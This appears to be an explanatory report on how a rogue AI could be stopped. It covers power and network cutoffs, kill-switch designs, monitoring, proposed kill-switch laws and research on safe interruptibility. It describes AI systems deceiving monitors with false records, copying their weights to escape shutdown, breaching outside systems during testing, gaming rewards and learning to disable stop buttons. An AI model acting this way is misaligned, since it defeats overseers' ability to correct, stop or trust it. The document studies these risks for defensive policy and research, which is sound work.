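Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) describes the problem as mainly legal. Grid rules have no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, and their drafters did not foresee a building whose computers could endanger people thousands of miles away without human direction. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI could copy itself elsewhere while they waited. Colgan and colleagues still consider the courts the realistic route if private companies will not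 act voluntarily, and call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop".

The event of July 2026 supports the view that engineering is not the main obstacle. The grid lost 3,800 megawatts of demand without warning, and its frequency rose from the normal 60 hertz to 60.092. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, with no significant effect on reliability. A planned disconnection of one building would be far smaller. Very large disconnections could still be dangerous, and NERC has warned that sudden ones will start to threaten the grid's stability as data centres grow and cluster together.

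Regulators are currently trying to keep data centres connected to the grid during minor faults, so that thousands of megawatts of demand do not disappear at once. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards for data centres by the end of the year. Requirements on how large a voltage dip the centres must tolerate should follow in 2027. These rules will make the grid steadier, but they won't give anyone the power to switch off a dangerous AI system.

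Legal obstacles matter most when the danger is moderate. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard them if civilisation were at stake. But an agent that is robbing companies or disrupting hospitals could do a lot of damage without creating that kind of emergency, and a data centre's lawyers would have time to object. The white paper also criticises current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

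### An agent on leased hardware

The white paper's main example is a firm that sells cyber operations. The firm runs its own version of a licensed model as an agent, on rented machines in a data centre where many companies lease space. The model's developer has no control over that version, so step 3 has failed before anything goes wrong.

Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's legitimate account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach, and step 2 fails too. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people defending against it. The firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual because the agent supplies it with false records.

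In some ways this is a favourable case for pulling the plug, because the agent runs on specific machines in one building and the building's operator could turn them off. But the operator only rents out the space and cannot see what the agent is doing. Its customer reports no problem, and a mistaken shutdown could put it in breach of contract, so it may well want a court order first.

This hypothetical case shows gaps in responsibility between companies, but not how likely such an incident is. Each company behaves in an ordinary way, yet the companies that trained, use and host the model each lack either the knowledge or the authority to stop it.

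Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. For such an agent, a slow shutdown is late but still effective. For one that can move, the shutdown has to win a race:

*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>cut</sub> < *t*<sub>move</sub>

The terms on the left are the times needed to notice the problem, get authority to act, and stop the machines, including any time they run on backup power. The term on the right is the time the agent needs to start running somewhere else. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer a 400-gigabyte model in a little over five minutes. If *t*<sub>decide</sub> includes a court hearing, the agent would be running elsewhere before the authorities could stop the machines, even if they noticed the problem immediately.

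To move, the agent would need to do more than copy a file. It would also need permission to read the weights, a way to send them out of the building, and suitable chips to run them elsewhere. The white paper's assumption is therefore more reasonable for a very large closed model than for a small one whose weights are already public.

### Cutting the network instead

If the operator disconnects every network link, the machines may keep running for days on the data centre's generators, but the agent can no longer send instructions, use credentials on outside systems or copy itself over the network. Leaving the power on also lets investigators examine the running machines, including data held only in memory, which a sudden power cut would erase.

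The owner can usually cut the electricity or the network quickly. Michael Vermeer of RAND compared a local cut-off to unplugging a cable. He told Hall that existing security tools could also isolate a system if defenders know where it is running. An operator can often cut off one customer's machines and leave the rest of the building online.

Forcing a disconnection from outside is much harder. Large data centres buy connections from several carriers so that one damaged cable does not take them offline. The authorities would have to find every carrier and get each one to act, and the agent could continue over any route they missed. Colgan and colleagues add that the relevant legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both.

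Disconnecting a system does not stop copies of it running elsewhere, and stolen credentials keep working until their owners cancel them. If the system controls physical equipment on the same site, the network cut has to include its internal connections to that equipment.

### Stopping a system everywhere

Vermeer is confident about local action, but not about action worldwide. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2025), examines three extreme measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. The study assumes that an AI system has spread, or is about to spread, across the world and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. It leaves out local power cuts and persuasion, and Vermeer describes the analysis as preliminary.

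Nuclear weapons exploded in space would produce a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics over a wide area. Nobody knows how well this would work against real computers, because buildings and modern devices provide some protection. Electricity networks may be more exposed than the data centres they supply, so people could lose the power, communications and computers they needed to fight the AI system, while the system recovered from backups. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 detonations. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the operation for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option is likely to be highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances.

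An internet shutdown would aim to keep copies of the system from spreading or coordinating. It could target how traffic is routed, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, or the physical connections. There are few points from which anyone could turn off the whole internet. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Many of the organisations involved are outside the United States. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in any useful time, and doubts that disabling the directory would stop a capable AI system, which might not need website names.

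Even a partial shutdown would do serious damage, because finance, public safety, traffic control, industry and the armed forces all use the internet. It would also only contain the AI system, so people would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise that work without the internet.

The remaining option is specialised AI tools that attack the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the system needs, while "hunter/killer" programs would find and remove its copies. These tools could be more selective than a pulse or an internet shutdown. But they are speculative, they might fail against a sophisticated opponent, and people could lose control of them too. A tool that spreads by itself onto other people's computers would also cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

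Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to provide a reliable solution, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing such a situation matters most. The study covers only a few measures that one country might take on its own, so it does not show that a worldwide response is impossible. International cooperation could reduce some of the obstacles.

Vermeer thinks that if the targets are known, cutting power to a group of data centres, or to a region, would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. But in a regional cut, most homes would lose power at once because they have no generator, while the data centres would keep running on backup power. Officials would have to stop the data centres' generators too, and if they can send people to do that, they may not need to black out the region.

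### Where unplugging works best

Unplugging is most dependable when one company runs an AI system on its own machines, knows where they all are, and notices the problem early. Suppose a developer is testing an agent on its own cluster, and an alert shows the agent trying to reach systems unrelated to its task. The staff on duty can disconnect the cluster, end the running instances and, if necessary, turn off the machines and their backup power, all without involving a judge, a utility or another company. Because the agent is still in testing, no hospital or bank loses a service.

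The owner also has to be willing to shut the system off, and critics doubt that companies will be. According to *Can we just pull the plug?*, companies that saw AI systems planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as the AI being too incompetent to succeed. Some of these dismissals may have been fair, since a plan that could not have worked is a poor reason to withdraw a product. But a company that has dismissed many false alarms may take longer to recognise a real one, and the delay matters more as systems become more capable.

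Early detection may be the hardest part to guarantee. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School and Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute both told Hall that better monitoring is key to catching incidents before they escalate. If an alert comes within minutes, the owner may only have to turn off one cluster. If it comes after several weeks, as in the example of the leased hardware, turning off the servers will stop the agent's work there, but a few hundred organisations will still have to find and close the access it created.

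## Kill switches and the people who would use them

A factory's emergency stop also cuts power, but engineers plan the cut in advance and put the control within reach of the people who may need it. The control is usually a large red button beside the machine, and pressing it overrides whatever the machine is doing. The button stays down until someone releases it, and releasing it does not restart the machine, because a worker may still have an arm inside.

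The wiring of a stop button matters as much as the button itself. In a typical design, current flows through the stop circuit while the machine is allowed to run, and pressing the button breaks the circuit. A cut wire or loose connection also breaks it. Engineers call this design fail-safe because such a fault stops the machine instead of leaving it without protection.

Refineries and chemical plants can't rely on a person to notice every dangerous change in pressure, so they use safety instrumented systems, which shut a process down automatically when sensors detect unsafe conditions. These systems usually have their own sensors, controllers and valves, so that a fault in the plant's ordinary controls does not disable them too. Engineers test them on a schedule and decide in advance what a safe stop involves, since a reactor may still need cooling after its supply of chemicals stops.

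In *AI Kill Switches*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in November 2026, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji start from these industrial systems and ask what an AI equivalent would involve. A factory worker can see the machine, knows the button is connected to it, and needs nobody's permission to press it. The operator of a cloud-based agent may have none of these advantages. Dylan Baker told Hall that boiling so many interconnected technologies down to one switch is "reductive". Eran Kahana prefers to think of a kill switch as a set of actions that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system.

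### Where an AI system can be stopped

Feldgoise and colleagues sort these actions by level, from the hardware up to the software through which an AI system acts. At each level they identify an "intervention owner", who has the technical control to carry out a shutdown and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. The table follows their approach and gives examples of typical intervention owners and actions.

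| Level | Who usually controls it | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The cloud provider or the data centre's operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect every chip in a cluster |
| Data centre | The data centre's operator | Turn off one customer's machines | Turn off the building |
| Network | Internet carriers, the cloud provider or the data centre's operator | Block one address for a time | Cut the connections between many addresses |
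| Model access | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Suspend one account | End access for every user |
| Agent software | The company that uses the agent, or its software supplier | Halt one task | Halt every agent the company runs |

The levels overlap with the sequence of responses in the Brown University white paper, but here the aim is to find the least disruptive action that will end the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model to write fraudulent messages, the developer can suspend the criminal's account without affecting other customers. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast this kind of misuse with an agent that has left its restricted environment without its operator's knowledge. Stopping that agent may require broad actions at several levels, and the companies responsible for those levels would have to coordinate.

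Companies can already buy kill switches for agents. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that is a supplier's claim about its own product. The switch works only on agents that the company has already put under MuleSoft's control.

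Stopping the model does not cancel actions an agent has already started. If a trading firm's agent has placed 500 orders in a queue, turning off the model prevents new orders, but those 500 will still go through, so the firm also needs a way to freeze the queue. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*, written for financial technology firms, recommends that operators also be able to revoke credentials, block the agent's tools and lock sensitive data. To use these controls quickly, the firm needs an up-to-date record of where its AI systems run, what they can access and which parts of the business depend on them.

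Suspending accounts does not stop downloaded copies of open-weight models. To stop those, the authorities would have to act on the chips, the building or the network, which is more likely to affect other people.

### A signal to stop or permission to run

Most of these controls are commands that must be received and carried out. If a network fault blocks the command, or the program that should carry it out has crashed, the system keeps running. The command also has to reach every copy of the system, including any that the sender does not know about.

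A keep-alive signal works the opposite way to a kill switch: the system stops when the signal ceases. Many trains have a similar device, which applies the brakes if the driver stops pressing a pedal. Mark Nitzberg suggested to Hall that manufacturers could build this into every data-centre chip, so that the chip would operate only if it received a message from the authorities every minute.

Researchers have proposed related designs for several years. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) described hardware that would run a program only if it came with a mathematical proof that it met agreed safety rules. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a chip that would run only with a valid "operating license". This is closer to existing technology, because the chip only has to check that the licence is genuine, not that the program is safe.

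An expiring token, a credential that stops working after a set time unless someone renews it, applies the same principle to an agent's access. Suppose a company's agents use tokens that last one hour to read a customer database. If the company stops renewing the tokens, every agent loses access within the hour, and after half an hour on average, without anyone having to find the agents first.

For a system with many copies, the main advantage of keep-alive signals and expiring tokens is that an operator can stop every copy by withholding the regular permission it needs to continue. An operator who has to stop 50 copies one at a time can easily miss one. The advantage disappears where nothing checks for permission. A chip-based licence scheme cannot stop a copy running on an ordinary chip, and an agent that has obtained a permanent password does not need the expiring token. Axios reports that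 current versions of the chip technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the mechanism.

If 100,000 chips each need one signal a minute, the sender has to issue about 1,700 signals a second, which is a modest load for a cloud company. Stopping machines by accident is a bigger problem.

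Suppose a chip expects a message every minute, or 1,440 a day, and one message in 1,000 goes missing at random. If the chip stops after a single missed message, it will stop by mistake about 1.4 times a day, which is too often for a service that splits each model across tens of chips. If it stops only after three missed messages in a row, the chance of a false stop falls to about one in 700,000 per chip per day. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then have roughly one false stop a week, but a deliberate stop would take about three minutes instead of one.

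That calculation assumes that messages go missing independently. If the sender breaks down, every chip misses its messages at the same time. A sender that works 99.99% of the time is still down for about 53 minutes a year, and a three-minute limit would turn most long breakdowns into a complete shutdown. Operators could add independent backup senders, but these would give an intruder more places from which to keep a dangerous system running. They could also let chips run longer without a signal, but that would delay every deliberate stop.

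The choice between a keep-alive signal and a stop command depends on what happens when the system stops. A developer testing a new agent on its own cluster loses little from an accidental stop, so a keep-alive signal with a short time limit suits it. If an agent orders a hospital's supplies, an hour without service could do more harm than a few extra minutes of a fault, so the hospital may prefer a stop command and a tested backup method of ordering.

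### From the first alarm to a confirmed stop

The fastest switch is no use until someone decides to use it. A decision to stop an AI system runs through six links:

1. **Detect.** A person or a monitoring program notices that something is wrong.
2. **Trace.** Investigators find out which agent is responsible and where it is running.
3. **Choose.** They select the least disruptive action that will end the incident.
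4. **Authorise.** Someone with the right to do so approves it.
5. **Carry out.** The owner of the relevant control performs the action.
6. **Verify.** Somebody checks that the activity has really stopped.

Feldgoise and colleagues suggest questions for policymakers that cover many of the same points, including who owns the chosen control and how to contact the owner. The contact details matter because a carrier or cloud provider not previously involved in the incident may receive the request from a stranger in the middle of the night.

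In a hypothetical case, an agent acts every 10 seconds, or 360 times an hour. If it is stopped four hours after the trouble starts, it will have taken 1,440 actions in that time, and 100 copies will have taken 144,000. The next table divides the four hours among the first five links. The times are invented, but they show where an improvement would help.

| Link | Minutes | Actions by one copy | Actions by 100 copies |
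|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 90 | 540 | 54,000 |
| Trace | 45 | 270 | 27,000 |
| Choose | 15 | 90 | 9,000 |
| Authorise | 80 | 480 | 48,000 |
| Carry out | 10 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Total | 240 | 1,440 | 144,000 |

In this example, a switch that worked instantly would prevent only 6,000 of the 144,000 actions, while approving the response in advance would prevent 48,000. Most of the actions might be harmless, such as opening a file, but investigators would still have to check all of them to find any harmful ones.

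The total is correct only if the number of copies stays at 100. If that number doubled at the end of every hour, the copies would take 540,000 actions in four hours, more than half of them in the last hour. A delay near the end of the process would then allow far more actions than the same delay at the start.

The total doesn't include verification because, if the stop worked, the actions have already ceased. If the stop failed, the count continues until somebody checks. An operator who sees that an instance has ended also has to check whether another has taken over its task.

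Detection is far from reliable. Anthropic uses an AI system to monitor its models for sabotage and, Axios reports, tested it on 40 simulated attacks in 10 trials. The monitor missed the same half of the attacks in every trial, and it caught only eight of the 40 consistently. Because the attacks were specially designed, the result does not measure the share of real incidents the monitor would miss. But it does show that a company cannot take the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong.

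A monitor can also raise too many alarms. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and its monitor catches half of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. That produces about 1,005 alarms a day, only five of them real. The company cannot shut down a whole model for each alarm, but it could pause each suspicious session while someone checks it. If every check took half an hour, the company would need more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts.

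OpenAI has limited how long its staff can take to decide whether to pause an agent. According to Axios, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI introduced the rule after its agents breached Hugging Face, and says it wants shutdown to become fully automatic for severe problems.

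The rule applies the principle of a chip's keep-alive signal to people's decisions, so uncertainty leads to a stop instead of more waiting. At one action every 10 seconds, an agent can take 180 actions in those 30 minutes, and 100 copies can take 18,000. That is an eighth of the number in the four-hour example, but the 30 minutes start only when the alert arrives.

### Who could order a shutdown

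A company can adopt such a rule for its own systems and later drop it. DW reports that an existing US commitment covering models before their release is voluntary and does not require a kill switch. Several politicians therefore want to make kill switches compulsory, and some also want to let a government order their use.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, before the breach became public, so the incident did not inspire the bill.

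The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Each company would have to be able to shut down the system, cut off users' access to it, and suspend particular accounts. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

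The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would work through the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill counts any of the following as a covered incident:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
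- the system does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second of these requires harm to have occurred, so the Secretary could act on early signs of trouble. The action must be proportionate to the incident. The bill also asks the Secretary to consider requiring companies to prepare a graduated response, which could begin with slowing the system down or disabling one of its abilities. After an order, the company must preserve the weights and records for investigators, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify this through an audit, an inspection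 or other evidence, which a simple duty to install a switch would not require.

The bill's reporting requirement might not cover the 2026 incident, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is generally sensible, since developers should not have to report a federal incident every time a test finds a problem. But in the 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a test. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left theirs. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company's lawyers could argue that the exclusion still applied.

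The revenue threshold leaves out many places where a powerful model can run. The firm in the Brown University example would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it, and the model's developer could not carry out an order to stop a version it does not control. The bill does let the government revise the definitions every year, taking into account how developers make their weights available.

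In August, Rep. Ted Lieu said in his office's *AI kill switch bill* (2026) that the bill had to pass that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the next Congress. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

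Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but would leave the decision to use it with the company. Feldgoise and colleagues list Senate bill 5417 among recent kill-switch proposals, and this may be the same bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators of both parties expected no AI legislation to advance. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

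On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that the requirement was too open-ended, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. The Senate did not vote on the bill's merits.

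Two days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". A governor's order mainly directs the state's own agencies. The state would normally need a law to require private developers to install a switch or to make them use it.

British members of parliament proposed a different kind of power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would allow regulations letting the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys, as a last resort in an emergency. Hale (2026) reported on 14 September that the government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The article's headline, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the argument that superintelligent systems created in the United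 States would still overwhelm Britain. A-Team Insight sees a practical problem too, since an order in one country may stop one part of a service while the backup and the software that manages the service are elsewhere.

| Proposal | What it would require | Who could order a shutdown | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | The ability to slow, suspend or shut down the most powerful commercial systems | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced on 23 July; sponsor still seeking passage in late November |
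| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | A kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States | The developer | Blocked on 16 September by one senator's objection |
| UK amendment | Compliance with emergency directions to data centres | The Secretary of State | Government had rejected calls for a kill switch by 14 September |

The proposals disagree about who decides when to use a kill switch, which is the most important question. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger the switches, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified. The House bill answers all three questions, at least in outline. The criticism applies more strongly to Kennedy's proposal, because a company that has a switch but no rule for using it can always decide to wait.

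### Owners who lose money by stopping

As Vermeer argued, owners have little incentive to use even a simple switch, because stopping a system costs them money straight away. They may also never find out whether the danger was real.

The problem remains even if the owner is well informed and honest. Suppose an alarm has a 5% chance of being real, a real incident would do $100 million of harm, and pausing the system would cost its owner $2 million. The expected harm is $5 million, so pausing is worthwhile for society. But if the owner would pay for only a fifth of the harm and other people would bear the rest, the owner's expected loss is $1 million, so keeping the system running is cheaper for the owner.

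Fines are one way to press companies to use a kill switch. Under the House bill, a company that disobeys a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company that only just meets the bill's threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so it would have a strong reason to obey. A company that earns $20 billion a year from its models takes in about $55 million a day, and the fine alone might not persuade it. The government could also take such a company to court, and the company would probably lose customers if it openly defied the order. The fine does less to make a company act on its own alarm before an order is issued.

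Rules that a company adopts in advance can help during that period. Kahana told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, an employee who pauses an agent is following instructions and does not have to justify the lost revenue. The rule's value depends on managers supporting employees whose pauses turn out to be unnecessary.

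Supporters of the House bill also dispute that control is bad for business. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network as saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Customers may well trust a product more if they know its maker can stop it. This gives a company a reason to install a switch, but not to use it on a profitable product when the evidence is unclear.

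### Users who depend on the service

Shutting down a system becomes more disruptive as customers build their work around it. If the government ordered a widely used model to be shut down, every business that relied on it would have to find another way to work.

A broad stop can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the dangerous system. A-Team Insight gives the example of financial markets, where trading, payment settlement and risk monitoring may all depend on the same data centre. Stopping only the dangerous program would be more proportionate, but it requires knowing in detail what runs where. Without that knowledge, officials might have to either leave the system running or disable services unrelated to the incident.

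Dependence on a system is a stronger argument for preparing narrow stops and fallbacks than for going without a switch. Any online service can fail without warning, so a hospital that could not keep running through an ordered shutdown is already at risk from an accidental one. The House bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when setting the rules, and suggests moving essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is quick to restore and familiar to users, but it may share the fault that caused the shutdown. A backup from another supplier or a manual procedure is therefore safer for vital work.

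Customers can negotiate safeguards without waiting for a law. TechTarget advises companies' technology chiefs to consider the ability to intervene when they write contracts with AI suppliers. A contract could set out who may stop an agent, how quickly the supplier must respond and what service will continue in the meantime. These are ordinary terms for a business to negotiate, and they would settle several of the six links in advance.

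### A switch in the wrong hands

An official with the power to turn off a company's main product could use that power to punish the company, for example by exaggerating an incident to put pressure on a developer that had criticised the government. The official could also make an honest mistake in a frightening situation. Kennedy's bill avoids the danger of political punishment by leaving the switch with the companies, but they then decide for themselves when to stop, even though stopping would lose them money.

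The House bill includes procedures meant to limit misuse. The Secretary has to identify a covered incident, choose a proportionate action and report to Congress. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

These limits mostly help only after an order has taken effect. The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders it, which can take five days, and if the Secretary does not reply, the request fails. A company that received a mistaken order could be offline for a week before it got an answer, and for longer if it had to rely on the court. But suspending every order during an appeal would let a dangerous system run for that week. Congress could reduce the problem by letting emergency orders expire after a few days unless a judge renewed them, so that the government would have to keep justifying them.

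A switch that can stop every copy of a widely used model would also attract criminals and hostile states, because one stolen credential might be enough to disrupt thousands of businesses. Operators can require two people to approve a full shutdown, which also protects against one employee acting out of panic or a grudge. But an agent that acts every 10 seconds will keep acting while the operator waits for the second approval. Operators can limit the harm from this delay by letting one person pause a single agent immediately and requiring the second approval only to shut down the whole service.

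## How learning can work against an off-switch

Unlike a factory machine, a system trained by reinforcement learning may behave differently after an emergency stop. The stop changes how much reward the system receives, and training adjusts its behaviour to get more.

### How a stop enters what a system learns

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, describe how this could happen to a robot that learns while it works:

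1. The robot earns reward for as long as it performs its task.
2. It occasionally tries a random action, in case that leads to more reward.
3. An operator sometimes presses a stop button because the robot is about to do something dangerous. That attempt ends early and earns less.
4. In one attempt, a random action happens to block access to the button. Nobody can stop the robot, so the attempt lasts longer and earns more.
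5. Training strengthens the actions that led to the higher reward, including the one that blocked the button.

Riedl and Harrison point out that hiding the button would not help, because the robot could still learn that some action, such as locking a door, makes its attempts last longer.

The effect is stronger when people intervene more often. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point and operators stop 30% of attempts before the end. An ordinary attempt earns 0.7 points on average, while one that nobody can stop earns 1. Training can easily detect a difference that large. If operators stop only one attempt in 1,000, the difference is 0.001, and chance variation in the rewards will usually hide it.

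A learning system can also avoid interruptions without touching the off-switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person then has to shut it down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort.

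### Reward hacking

The warehouse robot's rewards match its job, but the interruptions distort what it learns. Reward hacking happens instead because the reward is a poor measure of what the trainers want. Orseau and Armstrong mention a game-playing agent, described by Murphy in 2013, that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing.

Reward hacking matters for safeguards because a restriction can keep an agent from getting a high score. Suppose a task is impossible with the permitted tools, but the automatic check covers only the final result. Attempts that respect the restriction earn nothing, so if one attempt in 10,000 gets around it and earns the reward, training can reinforce only that attempt. Training at OpenAI reinforced this kind of probing, which is part of the background to the 2026 escape.

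This can happen without anyone interrupting the agent, so an algorithm that ignores interruptions would not prevent it. Trainers can remove impossible tasks and check both the agent's result and how the agent reached it. They can also penalise forbidden methods, but a method that escapes detection still earns the full reward.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learning agent that people could interrupt repeatedly without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. Their definition of safe interruptibility requires that, even after many interruptions, the agent comes to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

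To make this precise, they treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's choices. Let π be the agent's own policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let π<sub>INT</sub> be the policy that takes over during an interruption, such as standing still. *I* is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, and θ limits how often one takes effect. The agent's actual behaviour is then the mixture

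θ*I* · π<sub>INT</sub> + (1 − θ*I*) · π

The policy π is safely interruptible if, for any choice of *I* and π<sub>INT</sub>, θ can rise towards 1 over time while π still becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. θ has to start below 1 because an agent that people always stop at the same point can never learn what lies beyond it.

Whether an agent has this property depends on a detail of its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of estimated values, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for taking each action *a* in each situation *s*. Suppose an action earns reward *r* and leads to situation *s*′. Both methods then move the old estimate towards a target:

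- **Q-learning:** *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the best action available in the new situation.
- **Sarsa:** *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the action the agent actually takes next.

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Orseau and Armstrong give an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. An agent can stay in a safe place and earn 0.9 at every step, or move to a second place and earn 1 at every step. Without interruptions, staying is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8, and moving is worth 2. If an operator interrupts the agent in the second place at least half the time, and the forced action earns nothing, the average return from moving falls to 1.75 or less, which is below the 1.8 for staying.

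Q-learning still estimates the value of moving as 2, because its target uses the best next action even if the operator forces a different one. Sarsa's target includes the forced action, so its estimate falls below 1.8 and the agent learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change that makes the update during an interruption use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

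The proofs for the two methods assume a finite number of situations, all reachable from one another, and an agent that keeps exploring. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This second result is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent learner must come to resist interruption.

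The 2016 paper "Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether its result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers mostly use these methods for the reinforcement learning of language models, so the paper's proofs do not cover most language models that companies run today.

### A virtual world behind the button

Riedl and Harrison propose hiding the loss of reward from the agent. Pressing their modified button connects the robot's sensors and motors to a simulation, where the agent continues its task and keeps earning reward while a person steers the real robot to safety. When the person releases the button, one copy of the agent keeps learning in the simulation while a second copy, which cannot learn, drives the real robot back to work. The learning copy takes over only once the robot is back in a place that earns the highest reward the agent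 has ever received.

One experiment tested the idea in a small grid world. The agent earned 10 points for each step it spent on one square and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes pressed a button that moved the agent away from the high-scoring square. The agent could go to the button and disable it. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

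| Condition | Reward in a trial | Did the agent learn to disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions during training, with the virtual world | 9,967 | No |
| The same, but without the gradual return | 9,758 | No, but it did in a modified test |

Disabling the button required a detour that lost the agent only 22 points, compared with more than 4,300 lost to interruptions. Yet the agent that was interrupted only after training never disabled the button, because it had never learned that doing so would save points. Similarly, a language model's weights stay fixed during use, so it learns nothing from being stopped unless the developer later trains it on records of the event.

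The agent that learned to disable the button used Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong had proved safely interruptible. Their proof probably did not apply because it requires the algorithm to record an interruption as a forced action, and the agent in the grid world probably recorded it as an event in its surroundings. An engineer who chooses a safe algorithm may therefore lose the guarantee by connecting the switch in a way the proof does not cover.

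Riedl and Harrison did not prove that their method always works. A grid world is easy to simulate, but a robot with cameras would need a simulation it could not distinguish from reality. They also offered no guarantee for an agent that can inspect and change its own code.

### The off-switch game

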